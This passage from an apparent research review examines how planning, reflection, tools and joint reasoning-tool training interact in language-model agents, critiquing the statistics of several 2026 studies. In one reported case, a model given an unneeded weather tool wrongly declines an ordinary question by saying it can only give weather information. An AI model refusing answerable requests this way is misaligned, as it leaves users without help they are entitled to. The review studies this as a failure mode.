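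Structured reasoning and reflection each hurt when added to tools, but together they lowered the score much less than their separate losses would suggest. Liu calls this a synergy, although the three together still scored below tools alone. The 95 per cent interval for the interaction runs from 0.004 to 0.352 and is not adjusted for the fact that this was the largest interaction in the data. In the ten-run averages, the part of the interaction measured with tools is only +0.045, about a third of the original figure. At 70B the same calculation gives −0.054, and on GSM8K the interaction is close to zero. Liu presents the finding as exploratory, and it should be treated as such until repeated runs cover all eight combinations.

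### Length, wording and order

Liu tested whether the longer prompt alone lowered the full set's score by comparing real components with meaningless padding of the same length, over three runs. Two real components scored 0.198, while the equivalent padding scored 0.031. With four components, the scores were 0.177 and 0.024. Liu concludes that the interference comes from the components' content, not their length.

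The experiment can't show this. The padded prompts scored no better than systems without tools, so the padding probably replaced the tool block as well. In that case the comparison shows only that tools are useful. If the tool block was still there, padding cut the score from 0.233 to 0.031, and length would be far more harmful than any component.

The blocks' length is still an unlikely cause, because all five total about 1,600 characters, less than a page of text. The writing they require is a more plausible cause, because a model that must state its plan, notes, evidence and self-assessment may use up its 256 tokens before it gets to a command.

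The wording of the blocks also matters. Tools alone beat the full set with all three paraphrases of the prompts that Liu tested, by 3, 20 and 13 per cent, though a gap of 3 per cent is close to nothing. The ranking of six combinations changed a great deal between paraphrases, with rank correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order. The order of the blocks, which most developers would choose without thinking, also made a difference. In a preliminary test with 200 questions, the best arrangement of a prompt with planning and tools scored 62 per cent higher than the worst, which is about twice the advantage of tools alone over the full set.

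### Stronger models

In the study, more capable models showed less interference. On HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 24 per cent lower with all five components than with the best combination, and the 70B version scored 16 per cent lower. The loss was also smaller in the larger Qwen model. The 3B model scored 0.161 with all five components and 0.226 with tools alone, while the 7B model scored 0.218 and 0.233 respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no loss with all five.

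Liu describes this as saturation, in which unnecessary instructions no longer harm a capable model's performance but don't improve it either. The Haiku results are inconsistent, because all the scores reportedly lie between 0.395 and 0.398, yet adding memory to one combination reportedly lowered the score by 5 per cent, which would put it well outside that range. The 70B model also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, and every result in this comparison except that for Llama-3.1-8B comes from one run, so the study cannot establish the trend, though it is plausible.

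Newer experiments have given conflicting results on the role of model strength. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with and without planning on real software faults from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. Planning raised the success rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6 to 25.2 per cent. The three stronger models did 0.4 to 2.6 points worse with planning, but none of these differences was significant. This is nearly the reverse of Liu's result, in which planning hurt the small model.

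Fan and colleagues gave the model a stored plan, which it could update and which the harness showed it again at every turn, whereas Liu's planning component was a few sentences of advice. With the stored plan, the share of runs that the weakest model ended before changing any file fell from 69 to 28 per cent. The term "planning" covers such different designs that neither result settles whether agents should plan.

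Extra components can make even strong models perform worse. The largest model that Fan and colleagues tested, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 69.4 per cent of the tasks with a bare command line and 65.8 per cent when it also had ready-made tools for reading, editing and searching files, a significant difference. The simpler system also cost less than half as much per task. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) likewise found no steady relation between a model's strength and the amount of harness it needs. In its 432 runs, a leading chat model did best with a light harness, while a leading reasoning model did best with a strict one.

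In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating Liu's design with a stronger model. They had GPT-5.2 translate 400 theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three aids: error messages from Lean, a search for existing definitions, and first drafts from a smaller specialised model.

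| Active aids | Faithful translations |
|---|---|
| None | 19.75% |
| Drafts | 24.50% |
| Search | 33.00% |
| Search and drafts | 36.00% |
| Error messages | 61.25% |
| Error messages and search | 62.00% |
| Error messages and drafts | 58.75% |
| All three | 60.50% |

Each aid helps alone, so these scores allow a cleaner test than Liu's. Combining error messages with drafts produces a joint loss, but the loss is 2.5 points, or ten theorems, in a single set of scores. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect of drafts is about six points wide, so the loss could easily be chance. Error messages and search have a much larger negative contrast, −12.5 points, but still score best together. This is redundancy, because search mostly finds information that the error messages would also have supplied. *OneDayAgent* (2026) reports the same pattern for GLM-5.2 with two other components, splitting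 up a task and checking the result. Using both gave the highest score, 0.821, but the gain was smaller than the two separate gains added together.

Sometimes the full system performs best. In *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026), the fully equipped agent did best with each of two models. *SHarP* (2026) removed modules from existing harnesses and found that the research agent PaperQA2 scored highest with all its modules, while the coding agent OpenHands did better and cost less without some of them. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) compared eight full harness revisions with each of their two components alone. Six of the full revisions were more reliable than either component. In one of these, the components lowered the original system's score of 69.9 to 69.1 and 68.0 when tested separately, but raised it to 72.6 when combined.

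## Tool calling and the model's own reasoning

Giving a language model a calculator can lower its score on school arithmetic, even though the calculator makes no mistakes. The model can still request the wrong calculation or misuse the result, and the instructions for the tool may discourage the written reasoning it would otherwise do. In the baker problem, a model may use the calculator to multiply 12 × 8 and then submit 96 as its answer, without subtracting the 30 rolls sold.

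### The tool-use tax

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They measured it by comparing four versions of the same system:

- Plain reasoning: the model works through the problem in writing and has no tool.
- Tool-style format: the model follows the formatting rules of a tool-using system, but still has no tool.
- Empty tool: the model can call a tool, but the tool returns nothing useful.
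- Working tool: the tool does its job.

Zhang and colleagues used 500 questions from GSM8K, and the only tool was a calculator. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. The questions appeared in their original form and in four noisy forms. The noise was background remarks, paraphrases, similar facts about other people, or rumours about the clip sales.

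Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 85.44 per cent right with plain reasoning and 84.84 per cent with the tool-style format. With the empty tool its score dropped to 30.64 per cent, and the working calculator brought it back up to only 52.08 per cent. The three changes add up to the total loss:

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points

The calculator was therefore useful compared with an empty tool, but the model would have done far better without either. The same calculation for all three models gives the following changes in points:

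| Benchmark and model | Tool-style format | Empty tool | Working tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

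The losses are much smaller on HotpotQA, where the tools could search and read sentences, compare values and calculate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one broken step ruins a chain of arithmetic, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence or from memory. The individual errors fit this explanation. With plain reasoning, Qwen3-4B correctly answered 79 per cent of the GSM8K questions it got wrong with a calculator, but only 23 per cent of the HotpotQA questions it got wrong with tools.

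To explain why a useful calculator's benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks, Zhang and colleagues measured "capability overlap". They took the questions that a model got right with the working tool but wrong with the empty one, and counted how many it also got right by plain reasoning. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this was 603 out of 673, or 89.6 per cent. The figures for Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini were 94.0 and 95.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the calculator mostly did work the models could already do.

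The overlap is less informative than it looks. Plain reasoning solved between 85 and 91 per cent of all the GSM8K questions, so a random selection would have overlapped about as much. On HotpotQA, the overlap was 67.2 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 56.1 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, well below the 84 and 87 per cent that plain reasoning achieved overall. The tools therefore did help disproportionately with HotpotQA questions that plain reasoning missed, but each overlap figure is based on fewer than 60 cases.

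In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write code to process images. For 93 per cent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of two tool-free models also solved the problem. For Thyme, the figure was 96 per cent. A high overlap is more likely when a solution from either model counts.

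### Noise, empty tools and prompts

In Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K tables, the tax is larger on the original questions than on the noisy ones, although they present it as a weakness that appears when distracting text surrounds the question. On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 per cent with plain reasoning and 75.4 per cent with the calculator, a gap of 17.8 points. Its gap averaged 13.2 points on the four noisy versions. Qwen3-4B's gap was 39.8 points on the original questions and 31.8 on the noisy ones, and Qwen3-32B's was 16.4 and 15.5. The gaps narrowed because the noise lowered the plain-reasoning scores and left the calculator scores almost unchanged. Giving Qwen3-4B clean text throughout raised its calculator score only from 52.08 to 52.48 per cent.

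The 54-point loss from the empty tool is also hard to interpret. The calculator prompt includes an instruction to use the tool for all arithmetic, and a model that follows it and computes nothing itself has no good way to continue when the calculator returns nothing useful. The loss may come more from the broken tool than from tool calling itself. The total of −33.36 is unaffected because it compares plain reasoning directly with the working calculator, but its division into two parts is less certain. A more misleading empty tool increases the apparent loss from tool calling and the apparent benefit of the calculator by the same amount.

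Guo and colleagues got a very different result when they emptied DeepEyesV2's tool outputs, so that the agent received no results from its code. The correctness of its answers was unchanged on 83 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task. The agent could still look at the original image, whereas a model that must not calculate has no other way to get the answer.

The prompts also differ in when the model reasons. The plain prompt instructs the model to work step by step before it writes anything else, then copy the result into the answer. The calculator prompt asks for the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards, when reasoning can no longer help. Part of the tax may therefore come from losing the chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues classified 58 per cent of Qwen3-4B's errors as cases where the model made too few successful tool calls to complete the calculation,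 as one would expect if it stopped without checking its progress.

In a further test, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the whole problem, whatever calculation the model entered. Qwen3-4B then scored 89.20 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24, still below the 90.72 it achieved by plain reasoning. This tool could also cause errors. If the model entered half of 48 in Natalia's problem, the calculator would return the final answer, 72, instead of 24. Adding April's 48 clips would then give 120.

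### The G-STEP gate

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of the loss with G-STEP, a small classifier that acts when the model is about to submit an answer. It uses the record of the run to estimate the probability that more tool use would help. If that probability is at least 5 per cent, the harness prompts the model to check its work and make another tool call. The researchers trained the classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. They trained it mainly to recognise runs in which the model used tools and failed on a question it could answer correctly with plain reasoning.

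On the GSM8K test questions, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64 to 69.12 per cent, but plain reasoning, without a calculator or classifier, scored 82.64 per cent. A second version of G-STEP, which also told the model to reason in words before calculating again, reached 74.88 per cent and closed about three quarters of the gap between 50.64 per cent and plain reasoning. The extra gain suggests that the original prompt had suppressed useful reasoning.

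The better of the two versions recovered only 4.2 of 17.9 points for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 of 13.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B gained 1.8 points and Qwen3-32B gained nothing. With a threshold as low as 5 per cent, the gate may intervene in most runs, so it would be useful to compare it with a harness that always requires another step. If that harness did equally well, the benefit would come from the second attempt and not from the classifier.

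### Reasoning and tools switched on separately

The four versions in the tool-use experiment don't include one with neither reasoning nor tools. Without a score for that version, we can't calculate the interaction contrast or tell whether the calculator helps a model that doesn't reason. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) report scores for all four combinations of reasoning and tools for two sizes of Qwen3. They turned the model's built-in reasoning mode on or off, and either withheld tools or gave the model web search, code execution and a file reader.

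The evaluation used five benchmarks. GAIA contains practical tasks that often require the web or attached files, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition, MuSiQue contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) covers expert knowledge in many fields. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives the interaction contrast in percentage points.

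| Model and benchmark | Neither | Tools | Reasoning | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 4.8 | 15.2 | 8.5 | 21.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 44.9 | 39.9 | 50.0 | 45.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 18.3 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MuSiQue | 4.0 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 13.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, HLE | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 9.1 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
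| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 53.5 | 47.0 | 61.1 | 60.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 21.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 45.0 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, MuSiQue | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, HLE | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 | +3.0 |

The table shows no joint loss. The only negative contrast is for the larger model on AIME, where combining reasoning and tools scored the same as reasoning alone. This contrast reflects redundancy and amounts to only four answers on a set of 60 problems. Most of the other contrasts are too small to show that reasoning and tools strengthen each other, but they show no sign of interference.

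Tools did lower the GPQA scores. They lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 5.0 points without reasoning and 4.5 points with it. This resembles the outdated notes in the earlier example, and a developer who tested the tools alone on GPQA would have noticed it. For Qwen3-32B, the loss shrank from 6.5 points without reasoning to 1.0 with it.

Żywot and colleagues examined individual failures and found that the models relied too heavily on their tools. Sometimes a search returned a wrong value, which replaced a correct one from the model's memory. At other times the search found nothing, and the model reported that it had insufficient information instead of answering from memory. Reasoning also caused some errors, such as when a model concluded that a source was inaccessible without trying to open it. In another case reasoning helped: without it, a model kept calling a video tool that did not exist, and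 with it, the model turned to another source. However, training a model to reason can also make invented tool calls more common.

Both Qwen3 models kept their chain of thought when they had tools, whereas in the tool-use tax study the tools replaced it. Neither model did worse on AIME with tools. This fits the idea that the calculator prompt caused much of the tax, although the two studies also used different questions, tools and model sizes.

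Żywot and colleagues also tested a harness in which the model plans first and passes tool tasks to helper models. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B scored 55.0 per cent on AIME in this harness, compared with 36.7 per cent for reasoning without tools. But the model made no tool calls on AIME, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the harness, even though the two scores alone would suggest that tools helped.

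Tools can also do part of the work that reasoning would otherwise do. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) provides four scores on a set of visual puzzles:

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Single request | 15.50% |
| Single request with step-by-step reasoning | 30.00% |
| Tool-using harness without a space for written thinking | 51.75% |
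| Tool-using harness with that space | 57.50% |

Written reasoning raised the single request's score by 14.5 points and the harness's by 5.75. The smaller gain suggests that written reasoning and the harness provide some of the same benefits, but the full system still scored highest. The harness also divided the work into roles and ran solutions to check them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

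Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, found a related pattern in problems that ask for an arrangement satisfying a list of mathematical conditions. Access to Python raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran without its reasoning mode, from 18.5 to 70.5 per cent, and that of GPT-5.5 from 66.9 to 80.9 per cent. Similarly, *AgentHop* (2026) compared 19 models on questions about linked scientific papers and found that those with less prior knowledge generally gained more from tools.

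### Tools that the question does not need

A tool can lower a score even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten fields, each with its own tool. In the weather pairs, for example, one question needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?"), while the other asks which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered under four conditions:

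- The question needs the tool, and the tool is available.
- The question does not need the tool, and there is no tool.
- The same question comes with the unneeded tool available.
- The same question and tool come after an exchange in which the model has already used the tool.

Across all six models, accuracy on questions that needed no tool fell from 98.2 per cent without the tool to 63.5 per cent with it. The table shows how much the drop varied. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives accuracy with the unneeded tool after the researchers added an instruction to the prompt.

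| Model | No tool | Unneeded tool | After earlier tool use | Called the unneeded tool | Unneeded tool, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 39.0 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 16.0 | 97.6 |
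| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 83.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool in fewer than 8 per cent of cases. For example, it could identify an anemometer (an instrument that measures wind speed) without the weather tool, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B instead called the unneeded tool for three quarters of the questions. Size doesn't explain the differences. GPT-OSS 20B lost almost nothing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost a third of its answers.

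Earlier use of the tool helped some models and hurt others. With the tool available, the models missed 1,056 questions that they had answered correctly without it. After a successful tool call, they answered 410 of those correctly, but they missed 232 others that they had answered correctly when the tool was only available.

The added four-sentence instruction explains that tools are optional and do not limit what the model may answer. It raised the combined score with the unneeded tool from 63.5 to 88.0 per cent. Paturi and colleagues warn that the instruction can discourage tool use when a tool is needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those questions fell from 95.4 to 86.8 per cent, and GPT-OSS 20B's fell from 84.6 to 79.8. But Llama's rose from 35.0 to 87.2 and Flash-Lite's from 78.8 to 95.8, so the average over all six models also rose on those questions.

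Each model answered each question once per condition, and a Gemini model judged the answers. Neither the single run nor the choice of judge is likely to explain losses of 34 to 76 points on 500 questions. A judge biased towards Gemini models would have made their losses look smaller. The more serious limitation is that none of the tested models is a leading model of late 2026. Two of them were unaffected, so the problem isn't inevitable.

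Other studies also found losses, though smaller ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that access to tools lowered accuracy by 3.29 to 14.48 per cent on questions that models could answer from internal knowledge. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), tool descriptions also made reasoning worse, but the experiment couldn't separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of having to both converse and call tools. A model with many tools must also choose among them, but in the experiment by Paturi and colleagues a single tool was enough to cause a loss.

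This is a negative marginal effect on questions outside the tool's purpose, and it occurs without a second feature. A developer who tested the weather tool only on requests for current weather would miss it. Developers can catch it by including ordinary questions in the tool's own test.

### Tool-induced myopia

A tool may also improve the final answer while weakening the reasoning behind it. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "tool-induced myopia". In a typical case, the task is to find the smallest value of an expression. A model without tools derives the minimum, whereas a model with Python tries many values and reports the smallest it finds. The answer is right, but the search doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

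The researchers gave seven models 1,000 competition problems for which Python was useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 compared solutions written with and without Python and chose the one whose reasoning had fewer errors. The researchers judged reasoning only on problems with correct final answers, so that a wrong answer would not count against the reasoning.

| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | Solution with Python preferred |
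|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

On average, Python raised accuracy from 37.8 to 43.3 per cent, but GPT-5 rated the solutions without it better in 52.4 per cent of comparisons. Solutions written with Python also left out more of the steps in a reference solution, 48.8 per cent compared with 46.2 per cent for those written without it.

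Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs*, a summary by the researchers' own institute, highlights an accuracy gain of up to 19.3 points with tools and reports that models without tools win up to 41.5 per cent more often on reasoning. The two figures come from different models. The largest accuracy gain was o4-mini's, and its solutions with and without Python won about equally often. The 41.5 per cent figure matches the results for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without Python won 58.6 per cent of comparisons against 41.4 per cent for those with it. Python lowered this model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4 had the second-largest accuracy gain, and GPT-5 preferred the solutions Claude wrote with Python. In these comparisons, the two models that gained most in accuracy did not lose on reasoning.

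On other measures, however, Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse with Python. Claude Opus 4's score from an automatic grader that checks solutions step by step fell from 77.9 per cent without Python to 57.8 with it, the largest drop of the seven models, and o4-mini's fell from 73.6 to 67.9. Both models also left out slightly more of the reference steps when they had Python. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues caution that such graders do less well on long chains of reasoning, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

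Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that reasoning generally got worse as the number of tool calls increased. This is limited evidence that the calls themselves do harm, because harder problems probably require more calls and may also lead to worse explanations. In a manual check of high-risk solutions, the researchers found myopia in 54.3 per cent, with higher rates for models that used Python more, such as Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. They had picked these solutions because the automatic measures rated them badly, so the figure doesn't show how common myopia is across all solutions.

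When Python makes a model's answers more accurate but its reasoning worse, whether performance has dropped depends on which measure counts. A user who needs only the number is better off with Python on, while a student who needs a proof may be better off without it. The same question arose with the audio models that became more accurate but stopped using the required tags.

Training can reduce the trade-off. A one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as hints improved GPT-4.1's reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0 to 25.1 per cent. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then trained the model to favour solutions with fuller reasoning over solutions that leaned on code. Its accuracy with Python rose slightly to 27.6 per cent, and GPT-5 rated the trained model's solutions above the original model's in 58.2 per cent of comparisons.

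### Newer models

On problems that suit a computer, the leading models of late 2026 score much higher with tools. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) asked models to construct mathematical objects, such as the largest possible graph that satisfies certain rules. A score of 100 means matching the reference solutions on average, and there is no upper limit. With code and web access, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 91.90 to 143.16, Claude Opus 5.5's from 69.81 to 180.06 and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 34.85 to 119.35.

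These gains come from more than the tools. Without tools, each model could write at most 128,000 tokens per problem, while the versions with tools had two hours and no limit on total output. Web access may also have let the versions with tools find published solutions. On the 30 problems with a published record, Astra's average rose from 76 per cent of the record to almost exactly 100, and Astra never beat a record. The results rule out a general loss from tool calling in these models, but they don't show whether an unneeded tool would make the models worse at ordinary questions.

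Fairly recent models can still rely too much on tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 with search results that contained a wrong answer. Each model abandoned between 33 and 40 per cent of the answers it had got right without search. The estimates are rough because each model had at most 90 questions, and the 95 per cent interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14 to 55 per cent. Some of the original answers may also have been lucky guesses that would have changed on a second attempt even without search.

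The form of the tool call also still matters. Models usually request tools in JSON, a structured text format, but they can also write a short program that calls the tools. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that writing programs instead of JSON raised the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra by 10.6 points each, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8 per cent either way. The JSON protocol can therefore lower accuracy even in newer models, although the comparison doesn't include a version without tools.

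A tool can lower a model's score when the number of steps is limited. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry simulator raised the scores of five stronger models by 15.0 to 41.5 points but lowered Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score from 40.5 to 23.5 per cent. Gemini used up its steps on navigation before it could answer, and its score rose to 47.0 per cent with a setup that required less navigation. In the experiment by Pati and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the easier problems fell from 82.7 to 71.8 per cent when it had Python. The models had at most eight rounds of tool use and were not told about the limit.

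In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three open models from 2026 with and without three complete harnesses. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks, while one of them, ZeroClaw, raised Gemma-4-31B's scores on all five. On GPQA, each harness let Qwen solve 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but made it miss 18 to 36 that it had solved alone.

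A complete harness changes many things at once, so Zhou and colleagues also tested removing only the tools and their instructions. They tested Qwen and Kimi-K2.6 on two benchmarks, making four comparisons per harness. Removing the tools lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons with ZeroClaw and raised it in three of the four with another harness, OpenCode. In OpenCode, Kimi attempted each of 30 AIME problems four times. Removing the tools raised its correct attempts from 104 to 116 out of 120, but reduced the number of problems it solved at least once from 30 to 29. A user who gets a single answer would therefore do better without the tools, while one who can check several attempts and keep the correct one would do slightly better with them.

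## Training one model to reason and to use tools

A developer can undo the losses described so far by switching off a tool or rewriting a prompt. Training can cause a more lasting loss, because the same parameters produce both a model's reasoning and its tool calls. If training one skill damages the other, the damage stays in the model even if the developer changes the harness. To study this, researchers have to treat parts of the training as the features and train a separate version of the model for each combination of those parts.

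### Reinforcement learning on mixed text

Li and colleagues studied models that learn to answer factual questions with a search tool. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the text of the better attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training uses each attempt's advantage, which in its simplest form is the attempt's score minus the average score for that question. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25.

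An attempt mixes several kinds of text. To find a film director's birthplace, a model might reason that it needs the director's name, write a search query, receive some passages, reason again, search again and answer. Li and colleagues call the queries tool-use tokens and most of the model's other writing reasoning tokens. Training ignores the passages, since the model didn't write them. The update to the parameters is a sum over the tokens t:

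update = Σ m(t) × A × ∇ log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the model gave to the token, and the gradient ∇ log p(t) is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability fastest. The advantage A is the same for every token in an attempt, so a sensible search query counts as bad if the final answer is wrong. The mask m(t) is 1 for tokens that the model learns from and 0 for the rest.

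Ordinary joint training sets the mask to 1 for both reasoning and tool-use tokens. Setting it to 0 for tool-use tokens trains the model only on its reasoning, and setting it to 0 for reasoning tokens trains it only on its searches. All versions can still search.

### Capability Effect Attribution

Li and colleagues built six variants this way, including two hybrids in which one model writes the reasoning and another writes the searches. They compared the variants using Capability Effect Attribution, which the first version of the paper (February 2026) called Linear Effect Attribution System. The method expresses each variant's log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of up to six coefficients: one each for the base model (b), tool use (t) and reasoning (r), and one for each pair of these.

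| Variant | Log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Base: no further training | b |
| Tool hybrid: tool-only model searches, base reasons | b + t |
| Reasoning hybrid: reasoning-only model reasons, base searches | b + r |
| Tool-only | b + t + bt |
| Reasoning-only | b + r + br |
| Joint | b + t + r + bt + br + tr |

The coefficient of interest is tr, which is supposed to show whether reasoning and tool use help or hinder each other when they share parameters. Subtracting the tool-only and reasoning-only rows from the joint row and adding the base row cancels everything else:

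joint − tool-only − reasoning-only + base = tr

This is the earlier interaction contrast, expressed in log-odds, and it uses only four variants. The hybrids separate t from bt and r from br, but don't affect tr. Because the method has six equations and six unknowns, it fits any set of scores perfectly, so researchers can't use the quality of the fit to check their assumptions.

To estimate the scores, Li and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question from every variant and calculated tr for each question. They kept only questions that at least one variant answered correctly. They began with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of mostly simpler factual questions, and later added two more benchmarks and Llama-3.1-8B. In every case, most coefficients were negative. Accuracy was also much higher on questions with negative coefficients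 than on those with positive ones. Li and colleagues infer that the questions with negative coefficients need both skills at once, which makes the skills compete harder for the same parameters.

### Negative coefficients near the ceiling

Redundancy would produce the same pattern. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly in 10 of 50 attempts, and the tool-only and reasoning-only models each do so in 45. Their odds of a correct answer are 0.25, 9 and 9. For the coefficient tr to be zero, the joint model would need odds of 9 × 9 ÷ 0.25 = 324, or 49.85 correct answers out of 50. If it gets 49 right, it beats both specialised models, but tr is ln(49 ÷ 324) = −1.89.

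A joint model that answered all 50 correctly would have infinite odds, so a researcher would have to adjust the counts before taking logarithms. One common method adds half an answer to both the correct and the wrong count of every variant, which gives a coefficient of −0.96. Even a perfect score would therefore not count as synergy on this question. The estimates are also unstable at this end of the scale, since a joint model with 48 correct answers would have a coefficient of −2.60 instead of −1.89.

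On hard questions, the scale is biased towards synergy. If the base, tool-only and reasoning-only models all score 0 out of 50 and the joint model scores 5, the same adjustment gives a coefficient of +2.50. We would therefore expect negative coefficients on easy questions and positive ones on hard questions even if the two skills never competed for parameters.

Comparing the joint model with the better of the two specialised models would be more informative because it tests for joint loss. The published averages allow a rough version of this test, with the reasoning hybrid in place of the reasoning-only model. On NQ, the hybrid scored 0.435 with the 3B model and 0.438 with the 7B model, while joint training of the Instruct (instruction-tuned) versions gave 0.397 and 0.429. On HotpotQA, the hybrid scored 0.324 and 0.327, below the joint scores of 0.331 and 0.386. These results show no consistent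 joint loss, though small gaps mean little because the joint scores come from an earlier paper's training runs.

### Orthogonal gradients

Li and colleagues also looked for a conflict in the training updates. For each of 16 attempts per question, they computed one gradient from the reasoning tokens and another from the tool-use tokens, then measured the angles between the gradients. Gradients for the same type of token pointed in similar directions across attempts, while those for different types were nearly orthogonal (close to 90 degrees apart). Li and colleagues conclude that joint training has to follow a compromise direction that is poor for both skills.

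Orthogonal gradients don't oppose each other, however. Call the two gradients g and h, and suppose that g is the best direction for improving reasoning. A step along g alone, with learning rate η, improves reasoning by η g·g to first order, that is, as long as the step is small. A joint step along g + h improves it by

η g·(g + h) = η g·g + η g·h

If the gradients are orthogonal, g·h is zero, and reasoning and tool use each improve exactly as much as they would if trained alone. At a larger angle, each skill would improve less than it would if trained alone. With gradients of equal length, the improvement would be halved at 120 degrees and zero at 180 degrees.

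Joint training slows progress on each skill if every step must have the same total length. When the two skills' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √2 times as long as either one. Shrinking it to the original length leaves each skill with 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of the progress it would make alone, although the combined progress is still 141 per cent of that from a step spent on one skill. Assuming a fixed length is fairly realistic, because common training algorithms such as Adam rescale their updates. But this kind of loss mostly means slower learning, and about 141 joint steps would give each skill as much progress as 100 steps of separate training.

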